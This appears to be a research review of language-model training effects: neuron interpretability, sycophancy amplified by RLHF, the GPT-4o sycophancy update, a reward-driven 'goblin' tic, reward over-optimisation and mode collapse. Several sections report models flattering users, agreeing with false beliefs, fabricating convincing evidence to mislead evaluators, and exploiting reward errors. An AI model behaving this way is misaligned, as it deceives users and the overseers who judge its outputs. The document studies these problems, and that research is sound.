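Recent work on individual neurons, the units inside each feed-forward layer of a language model, is more encouraging. Researchers had long thought that most neurons were hard to interpret because networks store more concepts than they have neurons, which forces unrelated concepts to share neurons. This idea, called *superposition*, is one reason researchers have relied on transcoders and similar tools instead of studying neurons directly.

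In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that superposition was mostly the wrong explanation. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

According to Cammarata, many neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one concept and grew to include related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes.

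These percentages depend heavily on the tools and on what counts as a single meaning. In 2023, Cammarata's team at OpenAI judged only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable. Cammarata now puts the share for the same network at about 70%, based on a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition of a single meaning is too loose, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports.

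Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers working with Anthropic, reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying what neurons do to the output. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model became active for two unrelated inputs, a question about the Gospels and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and promoted the word "John" in both cases.

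A model's overall mechanism may not be simple even if each neuron is easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. An orbit model could likewise have thousands of neurons that each respond to a clear pattern of movement, without any of them computing gravity. Cammarata's findings can therefore be compatible with fractured representations, where a model uses several mechanisms for what one could do.

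The number of neurons involved in each prediction also grows with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss below 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is easy to understand, explaining one prediction may require understanding many more neurons in a large model than in a small one.

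### What could make neurons tidy

Networks A and B have the same prediction loss, so any preference for the tidier one has to come from something else. One candidate is weight decay, a common training setting that pulls all weights towards zero and so favours solutions with small weights. Vafa and colleagues used it in their experiments. The squares of the weights add up to 4 in network A and 6 in network B, so weight decay favours A.

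Weight decay alone isn't enough, because a third network could use the neurons (cat + car)/√2 and (cat − car)/√2, whose weights also total 4. But for a picture of only a car, the second neuron would have to be negative. Many networks apply a function called ReLU to each neuron, which replaces negative values with zero. With ReLU, the third network would give a cat output of 0.5 for that picture. Modern language models use smoother functions that allow some negative values, but these also act on each neuron separately. This makes individual neurons a more natural place to store concepts than arbitrary mixtures of them.

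The rest of the architecture also affects how easy neurons are to interpret. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that adding architectural improvements developed to help deep networks learn, while keeping the size and training data the same, raised the share to 99 to 100%. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general, instead of combining unrelated things.

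The data may also play a part. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the dataset determines how hard a network is to interpret.

Finally, training changes a network in small steps, so what a neuron already does affects what it learns next. With ReLU, a neuron that is inactive on an input receives no gradient from it, so it is easier to extend what the neuron already responds to than to make it respond to something unrelated. This fits the growth from "iy" to "do it yourself", but the same dependence on the past can preserve useless differences between networks. When Mutlu replaced ReLU with a version that lets some gradient through for inactive neurons, the difference between networks after 50,000 shared updates was 0.115 instead of 0.155. It was smaller in all five pairs, but five are too few to establish the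 cause.

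## Agreeing with a user's false belief

Someone might ask a chatbot whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and add that they think it can. Muscle can't turn into fat, but a sycophantic model agrees anyway. Preference training can encourage this answer only through the reward it gives to answers that agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this happens.

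### The covariance theorem

Let g be 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. The best attainable model under RLHF multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and divides by the total, Z. Its share of agreeing answers is therefore the starting model's average of g · exp(r/β), divided by Z. Since Z is the starting model's average of exp(r/β), subtracting the original share of agreeing answers leaves a covariance:

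change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's own answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when it tends to occur in answers with a high exponentiated reward. The same formula holds for any other measurable behaviour, such as length or hedging. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the reciprocal of the penalty weight, so a large β in their paper corresponds to a small β here.)

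For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the covariance equals

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)

where p is the starting probability of agreement, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average over corrections.

If every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correction, training with β = 0.25 multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5/0.25) = e², or about 7.4. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 148.

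| Agreement before training | After, β = 0.25 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76% | 98% |
| 10% | 45% | 94% |
| 1% | 7% | 60% |

With β = 0.25, a model that wavers at the start ends up agreeing with the user's false belief most of the time, while a model that almost never agrees at the start still rarely does. Firm knowledge in the base model therefore protects against this shift, although training can override it if the KL penalty is weak enough. The model also has to keep giving the correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. A model that answers correctly when asked neutrally, but agrees with a user's wrong suggestion 30% of the time, starts in the top row.

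### Average rewards and rare answers

When the KL penalty is strong, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change in agreement is approximately

p(1 − p) × (mean reward for agreeing − mean reward for correcting) / β

The direction of the change then depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between the two averages the mean reward gap. In the example with β = 5, the formula predicts a rise of 2.1 percentage points from 30%, and the exact result is 32.1%.

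With a weaker penalty, a few answers with very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 3. Corrections have a much higher average reward, and with β = 1 agreement falls from 30% to 16%. But with β = 0.25 it rises to 93%, because the agreeing answers that score 3 have their probability multiplied by e¹² before rescaling. Similarly, a few corrections with very high rewards can outweigh a higher average reward for agreement. So a developer who tests a reward model only on typical answers can wrongly predict whether agreement will rise or fall.

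### How raters' bias becomes a reward

In the reward model's training data, only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one directly show which kind raters prefer. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and there is enough data, the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer in these pairs equals the mean reward gap between the agreeing and correcting answers.

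A reward gap of 0.5 corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing answer 62% of the time. In the example above, that modest preference raised agreement from 30% to 76%.

Even if raters choose the agreeing answer most of the time, the average reward gap may not be positive, because log-odds give extra weight to lopsided choices. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine tenths of the pairs, and 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where agreeing is obviously bad. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so correction gets the higher reward on average.

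Real preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues show that the mean gap is at least the average log-odds minus

ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the raters' choice probabilities on these pairs, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an error of 5 percentage points and probabilities between 20% and 80%, the correction is 0.31. A 62% preference for agreement would still produce a positive gap.

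Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions make the bias toward agreement strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, provided the early evidence. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference data, on 23 features such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then used those features to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

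Agreement is often the right response, since many users' claims are true. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades each claim for validity. It examines three datasets: HH-RLHF, where paid workers chose the more helpful answer; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compared models' answers to their own prompts; and Community Alignment, where annotators came from five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

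| Dataset | All pairs | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple claim that people generally prefer flattery. But a reward model could still learn to reward agreement in general from data in which agreeing was mostly right. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid claims supports the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts, but only weakly, because the datasets also differ in topics, instructions and models.

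### Reward gaps in practice

Reward models sometimes score sycophantic answers above truthful ones. Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a simple correction 95% of the time. The sycophantic answer had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers had selected it from 4,096 samples and the correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

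Shapira and colleagues directly measured the mean gap in reward between agreeing with the user and correcting them, using questions from standard tests including TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others they challenged the model's previous answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, the researchers had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, then scored all of them with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and the results were similar for all three reward models.

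The researchers produced the two kinds of answer with different instructions, so part of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging or confident style. These reward models also favoured correction on most prompts. Whether a model becomes more sycophantic overall depends on the size of the gaps and on how often it agreed to begin with.

To test whether the gap predicts behaviour, they used best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Like RLHF, it increases behaviours that are common among high-reward answers. They applied it to a different model, a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on demonstrations. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap. We would expect this from the theory if gaps measured on one model's answers carry over to another's, so the experiment mainly shows that they do.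 The Llama model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had found more mixed results. Claude 2 became more likely during reinforcement learning to tailor its feedback to users' preferences and to repeat their mistakes. But best-of-N selection with the same reward model, applied to an earlier Claude model, reduced some forms of sycophancy.

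### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = β · log(m₁/m₀)

whenever this is positive, and zero otherwise. In the first example it is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which exactly cancels the reward gap and keeps agreement at 30%. In the example with rare high-reward answers, it is 0.85 at β = 0.25, even though the average reward favours correction.

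The model trained with this penalty is provably the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum among all models that agree no more often than the starting model. The penalty preserves the relative probabilities that RLHF would set among agreeing answers and among corrections. It doesn't remove any sycophancy the starting model already had.

The researchers have not tested the penalty in training. The penalty requires a program to detect agreement with a false belief, which is hard when an answer only implies agreement. A model trained against an unreliable detector could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

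### Wrong answers that convince people

Raters can reward a false answer because they miss the error, even if they don't want the model to agree with them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes such errors harder to spot. In one task, a Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with either a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes or a task-specific one based on human judgements of similar arguments. In the other, a coding model wrote programs and received a reward if they passed the two simplest tests.

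Evaluators then judged answers from before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programs, 10 computing and engineering students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The answers' accuracy barely changed after RLHF, but the evaluators approved more of them. The last column shows how often they accepted wrong answers to questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

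| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers contained more convincing fabricated evidence and fewer contradictions. Its incorrect programs became harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

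A later ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the training code for the passage task cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could raise its reward mainly by learning to sound convincing.

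The critics repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both networks the full passage and switching to Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they kept Llama 3.1 but withheld part of the passage again, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the other two setups, although they found that about a third of the prompts in the programming task were also cut off.

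In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team defends the setup as realistic, saying that many developers shorten inputs and raters often lack time to check long documents. But the original paper didn't mention either limitation. Its results are best read as evidence about training in which both the model and the reward lack the information needed to identify the truth, and they don't show that RLHF usually has this effect.

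### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

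The covariance theorem shows how this could happen without any change to the primary signal. Suppose the primary signal scores corrections 0.5 higher than agreement, while user ratings score agreement 1 higher. Corrections then lead by 0.2 if the primary signal has 80% of the weight, but agreement leads by 0.1 if it has 60%. If the model starts out agreeing 30% of the time and β = 0.25, the first mixture lowers that rate to 16% and the second raises it to 39%. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its own. Shapira and colleagues also expect the bias to be strongest when the raters wrote the prompts themselves, as the users who give thumbs ratings did.

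OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The trial relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to showing that the reward was at fault.

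The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user metrics looked good.

### Sycophancy in current models

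Newer models still give in to users, some far more often than others. *FIGS* (2026) tests models in multi-turn conversations and separates sycophancy from appropriate emotional support. With its baseline instructions, Gemini 3.8 Flash had 81 severe sycophancy failures in 390 samples and GPT-5.6 Sol had 50, while GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 12 each.

Instructions to stick to the facts reduced sycophancy in every model, to 3.1% of samples for GPT-6 Astra. But they also made every model fail more often to validate users when it should have. This failure rate rose from 0.9% to 25.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A general penalty on agreement could have a similar effect, which is why Shapira and colleagues penalize only agreement with false beliefs.

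Social pressure also affects models' answers. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) asked models about a deceptive intervention in dementia care, using prompts that increasingly pressured them to approve it. The table shows how many of seven quality criteria the answers met on average.

| Model | Least pressure | Most pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
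| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Mistral Large | 6.0 | 0.2 |

Sycophancy has not declined steadily over time. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave more considerations supporting the user's view than opposing it, with no significant trend since 2024. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), average sycophancy scores for three generations of Gemini were 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48.

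The text just before a question also affects how often models agree with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user there raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models.

### Are base models sycophantic too?

Preference training can't be the only cause of sycophancy if base models already agree with users. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began, and inferred that pretraining and training on demonstrations probably contribute. Pretraining data is an obvious source because it includes online discussions, where people often talk to others who share their views.

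The evidence from base models is mixed. Anthropic researchers reported in 2022 that large pretrained models strongly favoured the view a user had stated. But on two-option questions of the same kind, OpenAI's base models agreed with the user only about half the time, as they would by guessing. Two of OpenAI's fine-tuned models agreed more than 90% of the time, and one of them was not trained with reinforcement learning.

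The covariance theorem describes how training changes the starting rate of sycophancy, so it is compatible with sycophancy in base models. The starting rate does matter when deciding how much of a finished model's sycophancy to blame on raters, and researchers need to compare the stages of training to decide that.

Demonstrations may contribute a lot because there are so many of them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that the open model OLMo 3 7B was trained on 2.15 million demonstrations, each used twice, and 260,000 preference pairs, each used once. The model therefore saw demonstrations about 17 times as often as preference pairs.

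Preference training can also increase sycophancy when the comparisons seem unrelated to it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studied DPO on neutral pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers came from different models. Sycophancy rose during DPO, but training on the chosen answers alone produced less than half the increase. Six other methods that contrast chosen and rejected answers raised it at least as much as DPO. The researchers conclude that the trained model learns the difference between the two source models' behaviour, even if the chosen answers don't look sycophantic. Removing suspicious examples may therefore not help much. Filtering out up to 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible changed sycophancy little, although the same method worked well against other behaviours.

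## How a flawed reward gave ChatGPT a goblin habit

In November 2025, soon after GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward designed for a different purpose.

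The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, especially in conversations that used "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose. Its prompt described a playful, wise mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy's responses as in others.

### A word that came with a playful style

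The prompt could explain part of that difference, since goblins suit a playful tone. To see whether training contributed, OpenAI compared outputs the model wrote for the same tasks during reinforcement learning. The reward for the Nerdy style stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs without them.

This shows that creature words tended to appear in answers with higher rewards, but not why. The words themselves may have raised the reward, or they may have appeared in answers that scored higher for being more playful overall. Rescoring the same answers with "goblin" replaced by a plainer word would separate these explanations, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test. Training makes the word more common in either case, because a trait spreads when it tends to occur in highly rewarded answers (the covariance theorem).

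It is also unclear whether people ever preferred the goblins. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) attributes the reward to rankings by human evaluators, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated the scores.

### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But OpenAI found that mentions of the words rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if training tripled a rate of 1% with the prompt, it also roughly tripled a rate of 0.01% without it.

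A simple change inside the network could produce this pattern. Adding 1.1 to a rare token's output score roughly triples its probability, whatever its starting probability. The Nerdy reward favors a higher score under the Nerdy prompt, and hardly anything in the objective confines the increase to that prompt. This is only a possible explanation, since OpenAI has not published an analysis of the weights.

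OpenAI says the evidence "suggests" the habit spread from Nerdy training. The parallel rise supports this, but other parts of training could have contributed. A stronger test would be to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward and check whether the rise under ordinary prompts disappears. If OpenAI is right, the habit under ordinary prompts began as a by-product of Nerdy training, much like the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training, though far less serious.

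### Outputs that return as training data

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward favours playful outputs, some of which contain the tic, so the model produces the tic more often. Developers then use some of the model's outputs as demonstrations for fine-tuning, which makes the tic even more likely. OpenAI found many examples of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" turned out to be tics too, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

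Fine-tuning on demonstrations uses cross-entropy, so it selects for any tic already in the demonstrations, even after developers remove the reward that produced it. But imitation alone doesn't make the tic more common. If 2% of a model's outputs mention goblins and developers fine-tune it on a random sample of those outputs, the loss again favours a rate of 2%. The habit grows only if something raises the share of goblin mentions in the training data, such as choosing the outputs with the highest rewards or using Nerdy outputs as examples for ordinary prompts.

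OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026. It also removed the reward from training and filtered out data containing creature words, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with Nerdy, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had outside Nerdy. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI responded by instructing the model in Codex, its coding agent, never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

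OpenAI's account shows that GPT-5.5 had the habit and that its fine-tuning data contained the words. It only suggests that the data caused the habit, because OpenAI doesn't compare GPT-5.5 with a version trained on filtered data. OpenAI also doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 received the Nerdy reward during its reinforcement learning, which would be a more direct cause.

### When a higher reward means a worse answer

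The Nerdy reward was an imperfect measure of a playful style. Training against an imperfect reward can lead to *over-optimisation*, where the reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse. The goblins show that the reward was flawed, but OpenAI has not published a measure of quality to compare with it, so it is unclear whether answers became worse overall.

Measuring over-optimisation takes many quality judgements, which are expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used most of these pairs to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy. The gold score rose at first and later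 fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Two formulas fitted the gold score, one for best-of-N selection and one for reinforcement learning:

best-of-N: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the proxy. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-N selection works best at a divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to picking the highest-scoring of about 150 answers. At 16 nats, the gain has fallen to zero. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation.

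Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall alone. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. The gold score then keeps rising, by half as much as the proxy score.

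Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO-style methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score.

More comparisons help, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for their smallest proxy. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only 11%.

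Their theory explains why the gains are so slow. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 2M answers is on average at most √(2 log 2M) standard deviations better than a typical one. A KL divergence of K nats limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations. The divergence worth allowing therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

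### Cheap ways around the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

The KL penalty can fail completely if the reward has *heavy-tailed* errors, where extreme values are rare but not vanishingly rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a model can then reach an arbitrarily high average reward without becoming any more useful, while its KL divergence from the original model stays close to zero.

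Suppose the starting model's answers get a reward above t with probability 1/t³, so one answer in a trillion gets a reward above 10,000. Raising the share of these answers to one in a thousand increases the average reward by more than 10, with a KL divergence from the starting model of only about 0.02 nats. If those high rewards are errors, users gain nothing. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, such answers would be so rare that the same change would require a KL divergence of about 50,000 nats.

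Kwa and colleagues also prove that optimisation can keep improving real quality if quality has no upper limit, quality and reward errors are both light-tailed, and the errors are independent of quality. The two open reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the highest-reward sequence in 1% of answers would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. But they doubt that reward errors are independent of quality in practice.

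A verbal tic can develop despite the KL penalty, even without extreme rewards, because it barely changes the output distribution. Raising the share of answers that mention goblins from 0.1% to 1% can add as little as 0.014 nats of KL divergence per answer. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the model that maximizes reward minus the penalty makes this change if mentioning a goblin raises the reward by just 0.23.

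### Longer answers

Length is easier to measure than playfulness. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models against a public reward model. They then repeated the training, multiplying the reward by a factor that shrinks as an answer gets longer relative to other answers to the same prompt. The table gives scores on two chat benchmarks, with average tokens per answer in brackets.

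| Model and benchmark | Before training | Ordinary reward | Length-adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 66.6 (1,139) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |

Training with the ordinary reward at least doubled the length of answers. Training with the adjusted reward gave equal or better scores with little or no added length, so the extra words weren't what improved the answers. On AlpacaEval, the smaller model even scored worse after training with the ordinary reward than before it.

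Correcting for length can create the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using a short and a wordy version of each correct answer. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to a wrong one equally often in either version, but none of the five did. An older model favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

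Removing one bias can also push training towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem appeared when they trained it without the penalty.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that evaluators can't tell from scores on a fixed set of answers whether a correction has removed a bias or shifted it, even if they know the true reward of every answer. Developers therefore have to examine what the model writes after training on the corrected reward, and check for more than the trait they set out to fix. In the goblin case, they would need to look for new tics as well as count creature words.

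### Repeated rounds of RLHF

Developers often repeat RLHF in rounds. In each round, they collect comparisons of the latest model's answers and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues predicted that if a and b stayed the same in every round, covering the same distance d in k rounds instead of one would raise the final gold score by b · d · log k.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a small language model and a simulated rater. Over-optimisation generally decreased with each round, but the improvement levelled off after about three, and some over-optimisation remained. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best.

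When a round of training continued from the previous round's model, it often failed to undo earlier over-optimisation. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was more reliable, but it wouldn't remove a habit like the goblins if the fine-tuning data already contained outputs from earlier models.

New comparisons can even reinforce a reward model's errors. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show how this happens when a language model exploits those errors and its outputs are then used to retrain the reward model. In their experiments with small networks, the problem was especially likely when the reward model was too limited to represent what people want. That may partly explain why Wolf and colleagues found steadier progress.

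Gauthier and colleagues propose adjusting each answer's reward to account for how training on that answer would affect the reward model. They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, using another language model to judge answers to 817 questions. Excluding ties, the judge preferred the adjusted method to ordinary repeated RLHF 63% of the time when the adjustment used the simulated rater's actual preferences. This fell to 55% when the method estimated the reward model's errors from that model's recent changes, as developers would have to do in practice.

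## The narrowing of a model's answers

Training can make a model overuse a word, and it can also make whole answers too alike. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot five times for a joke about coffee and gets the same one each time, about coffee that filed a police report because it got mugged. Researchers call this *mode collapse*, after "mode", the statistical term for the most probable outcome.

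### Matching the spread or picking a winner

Cross-entropy favours matching the spread of people's answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, bound how far the model's spread can be from people's. If 60% of people give one answer and 40% another, two people asked separately would agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The probability that two answers from the model agree differs from this by at most the square root of the KL divergence from people to model. With a divergence of 0.01 nats per answer, the model's probability must lie between 0.42 and 0.62.

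Maximising expected reward favours always giving the higher-scoring answer, and only the KL penalty counteracts this. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) calculates how much variation in the model's answers remains.

Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward is then higher by log(p/(1 − p)). The best attainable model multiplies the starting odds by exp(reward gap/β), so

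odds of A after training = starting odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

With equal starting odds, a 60% majority and β = 0.1, the odds of A are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A 98.3% of the time. The table shows the result for other majorities, also with equal starting odds.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
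| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. Setting β = 1 would reproduce the raters' split, but a bad answer that 95% of raters reject would then still appear 5% of the time.

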